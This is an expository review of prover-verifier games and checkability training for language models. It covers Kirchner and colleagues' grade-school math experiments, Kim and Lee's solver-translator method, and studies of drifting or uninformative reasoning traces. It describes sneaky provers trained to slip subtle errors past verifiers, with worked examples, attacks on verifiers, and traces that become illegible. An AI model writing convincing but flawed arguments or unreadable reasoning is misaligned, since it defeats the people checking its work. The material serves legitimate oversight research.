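In the bit game, gradient descent provably reaches the good protocol in simultaneous play, provided that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and never becomes completely certain. If the prover leads, descent ends with the prover sending only neutral tokens. No comparable proof covers larger networks. According to *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), games between such networks need not have a Nash equilibrium, and gradient methods may cycle. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that these methods can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.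 A better algorithm would not remove the problem in general, since *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) constructs games in which no learning rule of a very broad kind converges to the Nash equilibria. These results don't prove that prover-verifier games behave this badly, but anyone who trains one has to test the verifier afterwards.

### Proofs that only a network can read

Networks that learn to communicate often invent codes that mean nothing to people. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes cooperative games in which most of the invented languages earned near-perfect scores but were impossible to interpret. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained pairs of networks to communicate about photographs. The networks' internal representations matched each other almost perfectly but did not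 capture what kind of object was in the picture.

An adversarial prover rules out some of these codes. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a classifier that has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands using a single patch. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture. A helpful prover could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and the classifier would always be right, although neither patch shows any part of a boat or an island. An adversary can exploit this code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. The classifier then learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so the helpful prover has to send something that only one class contains.

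That makes the evidence informative to the classifier, but people need not be able to understand it, because neither player's loss depends on whether they can. For example, a faint texture that appeared only in the boat pictures would be a good certificate for the network.

The protocol in the plus task is easy to understand largely because of how Anil and colleagues built the verifier. It could use the message only to decide where to look, so they could see where it was looking by drawing its windows on the image. A reader would learn very little from the 32 numbers alone. Anil and colleagues suggest building verifiers that resemble human perception, in the hope that the proofs will then be readable too.

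Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, restrict the messages instead. They report that games on raw pixels are hard to scale to large images and produce explanations that people struggle to understand. In their system, a separate network first converts the image into a list of concepts, and the provers may send the verifier only a few of them. The verifier decides from those alone, and it did better than the pixel-based versions. A certificate might then be "beak, feathers", which is easy to understand. But the concept network stays fixed throughout the game, and the adversary can only choose from its list, so the game cannot correct the error if the network detects a beak where there is none.

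## Grade-school math solutions trained for correctness and for checkability

Anil and colleagues' networks played their game with single tokens and lists of numbers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used ordinary prose instead, and later work with language models builds on their version. They trained a large model on school word problems in two ways. One rewarded only a correct final answer, while the other also took into account how convincing a much smaller model rated the solution. People then judged the solutions under a strict time limit.

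The team took problems from GSM, a public collection, and added 100,000 generated by ChatGPT. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? The starting model, which had been trained on some human-written derivations, answered in two lines: Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, and her father is 5 × 9 = 45. A reader can check this in a few seconds, so the model already gave something close to a certificate before the experiment began.

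### Rewarding only the final answer

In outcome-only training, a program rewarded the model when its final number matched the known answer. The model got many more problems right, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

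The reward did not depend on how clear the working was, so it did not discourage these changes. Solving a problem twice may even have helped the model catch its own mistakes. A long, repetitive solution can help a model reach the answer but be hard for a reader to check.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to say whether it was correct. The contractors could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The team told them to judge the whole solution, forgive clumsy language, and guess if time ran out. They never learned whether their verdicts were right, and nobody worked for more than four hours. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per person.

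In one sample task, a container holds a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird. The frog, beetle and toad weigh 50 pounds each, the snake 60, the bird 30 and the container 20. The solution gives the correct total, 260 pounds, but states that the frog "is a green toad" and adds the weights in one very long chain of equations. Adding the six numbers from scratch might well be quicker than following the chain.

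Each participant saw roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The team showed at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each version. In each round, the team dropped about a third of the problems because the model's 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect. The test therefore excludes the problems that were easiest and hardest for the model.

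The contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the starting model, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the outcome-trained model. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was largest on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where readers most need to catch mistakes.

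Some of the decline may be due to length alone. A solution that works through the problem three times takes longer to read, and the instructions told contractors that they might not have time to finish. With ten minutes each, they might have done much better. Also, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, whereas the contractors were judging the working too. A contractor who rejected a correct answer because of a mistake in the working would apparently have been marked wrong.

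### Later evidence on outcome-only training

Outcome-only training has since become the main way to produce reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain formally why it leaves the trace free to change. For a question x with the correct answer y, the model's expected reward is the probability that it gives y:

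π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every possible trace z. Two models that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one writes plain English and the other gibberish. Sullivan and Koller prove that under this reward a model's language can drift any distance from human language. Training a model to imitate fixed examples limits the drift, because the examples include traces.

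This proves only that drift is possible. In their experiments, drift appeared when the task was new to the model, so training could not simply bring out an existing ability. One small model they trained on grade-school problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Kirchner and colleagues' model was already fairly good at such problems, yet its solutions still became unintelligible, so unfamiliar tasks may not be the only cause.

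Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that making traces easier to monitor must harm performance on the hardest tasks. But their measure of drift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are) covers the answers as well as the traces. Suppose people get a question right 90 per cent of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but is right 99 per cent of the time. Its drift is 0.14, and this rises to 0.60 if the model is right 99.99 per cent of the time, even though the wording of its traces stays the same.

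Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if human-like working were followed by correct answers on a task most people fail, the words would no longer have their usual meaning. They leave open how much a given cap would reduce reward in practice. Their measured example is more persuasive than the theorem. They cite a report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that penalising this made the traces more readable but hurt performance.

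In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar trade-off in twelve open models. They gave small models longer and longer portions of a trace and recorded how often the small models then reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy but eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Because they used only traces that led to correct answers, their measure doesn't show whether a weaker reader would reject a false answer.

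### How a round of checkability training works

Checkability training adds a small verifier, which in the main experiment was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover. The prover is a single model prompted to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should explain a correct solution clearly. In the sneaky role, it should introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

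Each round has four steps:

1. Collect correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. Train the prover in both roles, using the verifier's scores in the reward.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection and begin the next round.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the collection of solutions carries over. If the sneaky prover finds a trick in one round, the next verifier trains on examples of it. The prover and verifier also train on separate halves of the problems.

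The verifier gives a solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any number. For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, its training loss is

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.13 when the correct solution scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

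The prover's reward depends on how its solutions compare with each other. In a batch of solutions to one problem, all written in the same role, let V′ be a solution's score minus the batch average. The main reward, which Kirchner and colleagues call signed relative convincingness, is

R = c · h · V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here c is 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose a batch contains four solutions with an average score of 1. The last two columns show the reward each solution would get in each role.

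| Final answer | Verifier's score | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover receives the highest reward for solutions that are both correct and convincing. A correct solution that scores below average receives −1, while a mildly convincing incorrect one receives −0.5. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose this ordering to prioritize being convincing over being correct.

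### What the theorem leaves out

Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of Anil and colleagues' theorem for games in which the verifier commits first. A solution fits its role if it is correct when the prover is helpful, or incorrect when the prover is sneaky. The theorem requires that any solution that fits its role get a higher reward than any that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. Under such a reward, the players are at equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution.

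As in Anil and colleagues' proof, an imperfect verifier can't be at equilibrium. The new proof adds that a helpful prover that gets a question wrong can't be at equilibrium either, because it could increase its reward by giving a correct solution.

Kim and Lee (2026) object in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this definition of completeness also requires correctness. A model might get some questions wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest.

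The theorem also puts no limit on the verifier's abilities. A verifier that had memorized every answer would satisfy both conditions, even if the prover wrote only "45". The prover has an incentive to show its working only if the verifier is too weak to solve the problems reliably itself. The experiment uses a small verifier to try to ensure this.

The main reward breaks the theorem's rule, as the table shows, because a correct solution can earn less than an incorrect one in the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the rule, giving a solution the verifier's score if it fits its role and −2 if it doesn't. This reward worked less well. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needs to fool the verifier should rise steadily from round to round if the verifier is becoming harder to fool, but with this reward it did not.

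They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles. Under this reward, a very small classifier could easily tell throughout training which role had written a solution. The verifier could then do well by recognising the sneaky role's style, without checking any arithmetic. Under the main reward, the classifier could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last round.

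### Rewarding convincingness alone

Another version dropped the roles and rewarded every solution with the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct. Ordinary training on human preferences works similarly, with a model of human approval in place of the verifier. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent, which meant it had learned to write incorrect solutions that scored well. The next verifier trained on those solutions along with correct ones.

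The verifiers generally became harder to fool in this way, but the benefit to people was unclear. In a pilot study with ten contractors, accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds, possibly because this reward does not distinguish convincing mistakes from convincing correct solutions. The main reward penalises the helpful prover for convincing mistakes, so it favours features that correct solutions have and incorrect ones lack. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the pilot's small size and flawed design could easily have hidden a real benefit.

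### Attacks on the verifier

In the main experiment, the sneaky prover needed more training in each round to write convincing incorrect solutions. Because it shared its weights with the helpful prover, training in the helpful role might have held it back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to fool the finished verifiers, using each of the three rewards.

These attacks generally took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. From round 1 onwards, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three attacks for up to 8,000 steps. Two of the attacks could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4. In a separate test, the verifier chose one solution from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by the helpful prover. Verifiers from later rounds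 chose a correct one more often.

Kirchner and colleagues require the verifier to reject incorrect solutions from provers of the same kind as the helpful one, which is weaker than soundness against every possible prover. This suits the practical question of whether to trust a particular family of models, but three training runs can't establish even the weaker property, because a prover trained with another reward or for longer might fool the verifier. They also didn't optimise the text directly against the verifier, as Anil and colleagues had done with their messages, and they describe their tests as far from complete.

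### How small the verifier should be

The verifier's size made a large difference.

| Verifier's computing power compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| One thousandth to about one sixty-third | Similar to the main experiment |
| Equal | Accurate provers but poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

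With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father contains repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". The verifier may have been too weak to recognise a correct solution, in which case the prover could gain nothing by writing clearly.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size because the two models are so similar. A verifier of this size might also solve the problems itself and compare answers without using the prover's working, in which case training would not reward the prover for keeping its working clear. The human evidence of poor legibility at this size comes from the flawed pilot, and Kirchner and colleagues say that badly chosen training settings might explain the failures at both extremes.

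It is hard to tell from these results which verifier would best stand in for a person. People can do grade-school arithmetic, so they are not obviously weaker than the prover on these problems, but the people in the study had only 45 seconds and no paper. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model helped people at all. On research mathematics, the gap between prover and reader would be quite different, and the best verifier size might be different too.

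### The accuracy lost

Over the rounds of the main experiment, the helpful prover got more problems right, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, but no more legible. The training made the prover much more accurate without the loss of legibility that outcome-only training had caused.

Checkability training raised accuracy less than training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at 60 per cent with checkability training and 80 per cent without it. OpenAI describes the gain from checkability training as half the gain from correctness-only training. Together these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40 per cent of the problems.

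Kirchner and colleagues call the loss a legibility tax. The term follows Leike (2022). *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as the ability a model loses when its developers make it safer or more useful. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. For example, a model that always needs two attempts to do as well as before has a performance tax of 100 per cent.

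If each attempt by the checkable model had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, and a perfect verifier chose between two attempts, the chance of a correct answer would be 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent. That is slightly better than the outcome-trained model, so the tax would be about 100 per cent. The real tax is probably higher, because a model tends to fail the same problems repeatedly and no learned verifier is perfect.

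Kim and Lee found a larger loss when they tried to reproduce the method with small open models. Their starting model solved 9.6 per cent of a similar set of problems. Outcome-only training raised this to 57.0 per cent, but checkability training raised it to only 22.3 per cent, just over a quarter of the gain. Their results are only loosely comparable with the original ones because they changed several parts of the method. For example, they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and they stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful prover's scores.

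The loss may be avoidable. In both experiments, the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the verifier, so clearer writing could leave less room for useful calculation. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. They also note that they could have stopped outcome-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

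### A paint bill that is 50 dollars too high

Early sneaky solutions were often easy to catch. In one problem, John spends 45 minutes on an exam and twice as long on another, and finishes three exams in three hours. The sneaky solution says that 45 + 90 = 110, that three hours are 150 minutes, and that 150 − 110 = 33. Each of these statements is false. (The third exam took 45 minutes.)

By round 3, some solutions had only one flaw. Tom and Jerry want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs 50 dollars. The sneaky solution makes four claims:

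- The rooms have a total area of 1,150 square feet.
- They need 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 gallons, which means buying 4.
- Four gallons cost 200 dollars.
- Each person pays 100 dollars.

The division is wrong. The result of 1,150 ÷ 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough, the bill is 150 dollars and each person pays 75. Everything after the division follows correctly from the false result. The rounding makes the error harder to spot, since a reader who sees that one can't buy a quarter of a gallon may accept the 4 without rechecking the 3.25. But a reader who knows where to look can easily catch the error, because three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, which is more than 1,150.

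A short program that recomputed every written equation would catch this error. It would miss the error in another round 3 solution that OpenAI gives, for the problem about Shawna's father. That solution says Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, not five times as old. A reader has to compare the solution with the question to find the error.

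The errors in the later solutions weren't all subtle. One solution from round 3 says that November has 11 days and subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14. Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of the solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This suggests that the flaws became confined to smaller parts of the solutions, and that GPT-4 could still detect them.

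### Whether people became worse at spotting the flaws

Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. The evidence comes from the same ten-person pilot, which they call potentially flawed. The contractors had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue might explain the decline. Practice probably doesn't, because it would normally improve accuracy.

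The main study with 75 people did not include sneaky solutions. Its incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes, which the reward had discouraged the prover from making convincing. The study therefore supports only a limited form of soundness for human readers, because they got better at judging a model that was not trying to fool them. How well they would judge a model trained to deceive them remains largely untested, though the pilot offers tentative evidence against soundness in that case.

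### Training needs the answers in advance

The method needs a known answer for every training problem, both to train the verifier and to compute the prover's reward. Once trained, the verifier can score solutions to new problems, but Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on the kind of problem it was trained on. They hope that training on many subjects would carry over to questions without known answers, but they have not tried it.

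GSM is also an easy place to start. Its solutions follow a few standard patterns, and the starting model had already seen some of the training problems. For many of the questions, working out the answer takes about as long as checking a solution, so a certificate saves a reader very little time. A fairer test would use problems that readers can't solve in the time they have.

Another weakness is that the method labels a solution correct if its final answer is correct, even if one of its steps is false. If a solution to the paint problem gave the area as 1,050 square feet, it would still reach three gallons and 75 dollars each, and the program would mark it correct. The verifier would then learn to score it above an incorrect solution, and may learn to overlook mistakes that do not change the final answer.

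## Rewriting a finished solution into a checkable one

In checkability training, the model had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text, and it lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two jobs, so that a solver could find the answer in whatever way works best and the certificate could come afterwards. For some problems, complexity theory guarantees that this is possible, even when the solver answers only "yes" or "no".

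### Getting a witness out of yes-or-no answers

Take the formula (x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z), and a solver that reports only whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the variables makes it true. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, describes how to get such a setting by fixing one variable at a time. Try each variable as false, and switch it to true if the solver reports that the formula is then unsatisfiable. With an opening question about the whole formula, this takes four questions:

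| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula satisfiable? | Yes | A witness exists |
| Is it satisfiable with x false? | Yes | x is false |
| With x false and y false? | No | y is true |
| With x false, y true and z false? | No | z is true |

Anyone can check the result by substituting x false, y true and z true into the three clauses, which all hold. This proves that the formula is satisfiable, even if the solver is unreliable. If the solver had wrongly answered "yes" to the third question, y would be false and the clause "x or y" would fail. If the formula were unsatisfiable, no series of wrong answers could have produced a setting that passes. Some errors do no harm. For example, a wrong "no" to the second question would make x true, but setting all three variables to true also satisfies the formula.

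But the final check can't catch a false "no" to the first question, because then there is no setting to test. *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) calls it an open problem whether a checker could reliably expose such an answer by questioning the same solver further. The methods known at the time all seemed to need a prover that could do some kind of counting, such as finding how many settings satisfy a formula.

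A formula with 50 variables needs 51 questions. If a language model had an independent 99 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of answering all 51 correctly. Its mistakes would often leave the user without a witness, but they could never make an unsatisfiable formula pass the final check.

Katz shows that the method works for every NP-complete problem. These are the hardest problems in NP, and every other problem in NP can be translated into any of them. The question of whether a witness exists that begins with given symbols is itself in NP, so one can translate it into a question the solver answers and build the witness symbol by symbol.

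### When answering is easier than proving

For other problems in NP, yes-or-no answers may be of little use. A quick test for compositeness shows that 8,051 is composite without revealing its factors, 83 and 97. A solver that determines whether a number has a factor in a given range would be far more helpful. The smaller factor of 8,051 lies between 2 and 89, so halving the range with each question would find it in at most seven questions.

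In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1991) construct a problem in NP for which no efficient procedure can turn yes-or-no answers into witnesses, whatever kind of witness one chooses. Their proof relies on an unproven assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. Under a similar assumption, Bellare and Goldwasser also show that for some problems in NP, a prover with access to all the yes-or-no answers can't efficiently convince a verifier, even if the two exchange messages and toss coins.

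Bellare and Goldwasser offer a natural candidate. A number x is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the same remainder as x on division by N. For example, 2 is a square modulo 7, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. A prover whose only hard ability is recognising squares modulo N can prove that x is not a square. The verifier repeatedly sends either a random square or x times a random square, and asks which it was. The prover can always tell if x is not a square, but has to guess if x is a square, because the two kinds of message then look the same. Producing y would prove that x is a square, but every proof of this they knew of required the ability to factor N, which this prover is not assumed to have.

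Open questions in prose lack both of the things that make the method work for satisfiability. A formula has a fixed list of variables, and setting one of them leaves a smaller formula that the same solver can handle. Once they are all set, a simple program tests the result. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a new timetable reduced train delays. There are no variables to set. One can ask whether the weather was similar in both years, or whether the railway counted cancelled trains, but every reply is another claim that needs checking, and no final test covers them all. (A formal language would restore both. "Is there a proof of at most 1,000 characters that begins like this?" is a question in NP.)

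The remaining option for prose is to have a model write the argument and train it so that a weaker checker can tell good arguments from bad ones.

### The solver and the translator

In February 2026, Kim and Lee proposed a method that first trains a solver, rewarding it only for correct final answers, and then leaves it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution in a form that should be easy to check. A small verifier estimates the probability that the rewritten solution is correct.

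The translator has to argue convincingly for the solver's answer in its faithful role, whether or not that answer is correct, and for a wrong answer in its sneaky role. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

Kim and Lee drop correctness from the definition of completeness because the solver will get some problems wrong. They require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is correct. Suppose the solver gets 57 of 100 problems right. The translator is still checkable if the verifier accepts those 57 translations and rejects the other 43, along with anything a sneaky translator might write. A user would then know which answers to discard, much as with the rejected divisors in Amit and colleagues' experiment.

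Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. The new part of the proof covers problems the solver gets wrong, where both roles argue for a false answer and a sound verifier rejects both.

As with Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, a verifier that had memorized every answer would meet these conditions, so the translation could contain invalid steps or none at all.

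### The reward when the solver is wrong

When the solver has made a mistake, a faithful translator must keep the wrong answer, but rewarding it for making that answer convincing would train it to mislead. Kim and Lee therefore reverse the sign of part of the reward in these cases.

For each solution, the translator writes four versions in the same role. Let v′ be the verifier's score for one version, rescaled so that the four scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The faithful translator's rewards are then as follows:

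| Translation | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, v′ = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Keeps the answer, v′ = −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

A translator that notices the solver's mistake and corrects it gets −2, the lowest reward there is.

The change of sign also has less effect than it seems to. Among four numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, none can exceed √3, or about 1.73. The translator's penalty for the most convincing argument for a wrong answer is therefore at most 1.73, while the penalty for a less convincing one than average is 2. The translator still does better to be above average than below, though its penalty is smallest when it is only slightly above. In the theorem, by contrast, the reward always rises as a translation that fits its role becomes more convincing. That reward would push the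 faithful translator even harder to defend the solver's mistakes, and the verifier would have to reject them.

### No loss of accuracy

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, as the starting point for both the solver and the translator. The verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B, a model from 2024 with about a fifth as many parameters. They trained on 16,000 problems from an enlarged collection of grade-school mathematics, half for the verifier and half for the other two models, and ran eight rounds of checkability training. These are the results on 1,024 test problems:

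| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it changed about two answers in the whole test. The number of correct answers fell by about one.

The design almost guarantees this result, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translator to end with it. A translator that deleted all the working and copied the answer would score just as well on this measure. Showing that the legibility tax has gone would also require evidence that the translations are easier to check than the solver's own text.

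The evidence for that is thin. Kim and Lee ran no study with human readers. They observe from samples that the translations became shorter and better structured. They also report that the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing false solutions in the second round than in the first. The extra training suggests that the verifier became more robust, but they don't report how often it accepted correct translations and rejected incorrect ones, which would measure completeness and soundness directly. An earlier trial with a verifier a third of the size brought little visible improvement in legibility.

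Kim and Lee acknowledge another possible main cause of the jointly trained model's low accuracy of 22.3 per cent. The model had to start writing its proof at once, with no room to work on the problem first. If so, a single model that reasons in private and then writes a proof might do as well as the solver and translator together. Amit and colleagues' best divisor model did something similar. It wrote steps of Euclid's algorithm, which a program removed before the verifier saw the proof.

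The joint model also had a harder start, because each round reset it to weights that solve fewer than one problem in ten. It then had to relearn the mathematics while learning to convince the verifier. Its accuracy began to fall partway through a round. A closer comparison would start the joint training from the finished solver, or stop it when accuracy peaks.

All of this concerns an old model on easy problems. A translator might not be able to do the same for a solution that few people understand, because it would need to follow the solution well enough to explain it.

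### The sum that went missing

Kim and Lee print their models' answers to a problem that asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver correctly calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before checkability training, the faithful translator spreads this solution over five wordy steps but keeps both calculations.

After eight rounds, its translation has two steps: the library lent 42 books yesterday, and it lent 3 × 42 = 126 today. The translation then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

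Every step in both solutions is true, so a reader who checks only the steps will find nothing wrong with either. The faithful translator left out the sum that separates the right answer from the wrong one, so the reader has to supply it. Kim and Lee describe this translation as getting straight to the point, but the solver's own text was a better certificate.

This is only one sample, and the missing sum is easy, but the reward did not directly penalise the omission. If the verifier could add 42 and 126 itself, the translator could score well without showing the sum. The verifier is much smaller than the translator, but it is also a newer model and may not have been worse at arithmetic. An unpenalised omission would matter more on a harder problem, where the reader might be unable to fill the gap.

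### Whose argument the reader gets

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the argument differs. They prompt the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the answer matches and on the verifier's score. If another argument for 168 gets a higher score from the verifier, training favours it.

The translator probably relied heavily on the solver's working, at least at first, because the same model solved only 9.6 per cent of the problems by itself. But the solver sometimes reached its length limit before answering, and Kim and Lee then added a short prompt that forced it to give a final answer. The translator had to complete these unfinished solutions, so it would have supplied some of the argument itself.

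*RECAST* (2026) goes further and omits the solver's working entirely. A model receives a question and another model's complete answer, and writes a first-person account of how one might have arrived at that answer. The account has to identify the task, analyse what it requires, choose a strategy, carry out the main derivation and check the result. It must not state the final answer partway through, and it has a minimum length because short accounts tended to turn into generic summaries. The result reads as if the writer were working towards an unknown answer.

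Such an account can still be a good certificate if its steps are valid and lead to the answer, but its style is no evidence that the solver reasoned that way, or at all. If the answer is wrong, a writer who has to defend it may produce a tidy argument with a new mistake, and a reader who finds that mistake would learn nothing about where the solver went wrong.

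## Whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning in forty tasks

Kim and Lee's translator could leave out a sum because its reward did not penalise the gap. One way to look for such gaps is to hide the question, give the reasoning to another model and see what answer it reaches. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran this test on forty kinds of puzzle, before and after outcome-only training. They also cut the reasoning short to see whether the model needed it.

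### Cutting the trace short and hiding the question

Suppose a model receives a question q, writes a trace t of T tokens and gives the answer y. To measure the causal importance of the trace, Yu and colleagues keep only its first k tokens and make the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability that it then gives y. The score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when they are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

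The equation 91a + 101 = 2103 has the solution 22. Suppose the trace has only four tokens, and the model's chance of answering 22 is 10 per cent after each of the first three and 90 per cent after the last. The divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 and 0, so the score is about 0.40. If the chance were 90 per cent from the first token onwards, the score would be 0, because the rest of the trace would not change it.

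To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete any exact copy of the final answer from the trace, which leaves t′. A second model, the reader, then predicts the answer from q and t′ together, and again from t′ alone:

SR = 1 if the two predictions match, and 0 otherwise.

If the trace for the equation contains "91a = 2002, so a = 2002/91", a reader can work out that a is 22 without seeing the question, so the score is 1. For a 4 × 4 sudoku, one trained model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules. A reader can't get the answer from that without seeing the grid, so the score is 0, provided that the reader can produce an answer when it does see the grid.

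Causal importance is evidence about faithfulness, since a model that would have given the same answer without the later steps probably did not use them. Sufficiency, meaning whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning, is closer to checkability.

### What happened on the forty tasks

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzle generators, each with a program that scores the answers. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks that their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, sometimes but not always solved. For each task, they trained this open three-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples, rewarding only the final answer and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The model had no earlier training of this kind. The reader was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

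| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Rank correlation between scores before and after training | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation between change in score and gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

The scores fell on a little under half of the tasks, so outcome-only training did not reliably worsen or improve the traces. Tasks that began with vague traces usually ended with them. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

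Both scores improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63 per cent of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. That percentage fits 17 tasks out of 27, in which case every decline in sufficiency was in this group. The threshold seems to come from the results themselves, so its exact value may not apply to other tasks.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning, so they repeated the training with an instruction to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces was on average five points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

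The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B, a model from a different family. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, it wrote "reasoning process here" as its entire trace, copying the placeholder from its instructions.

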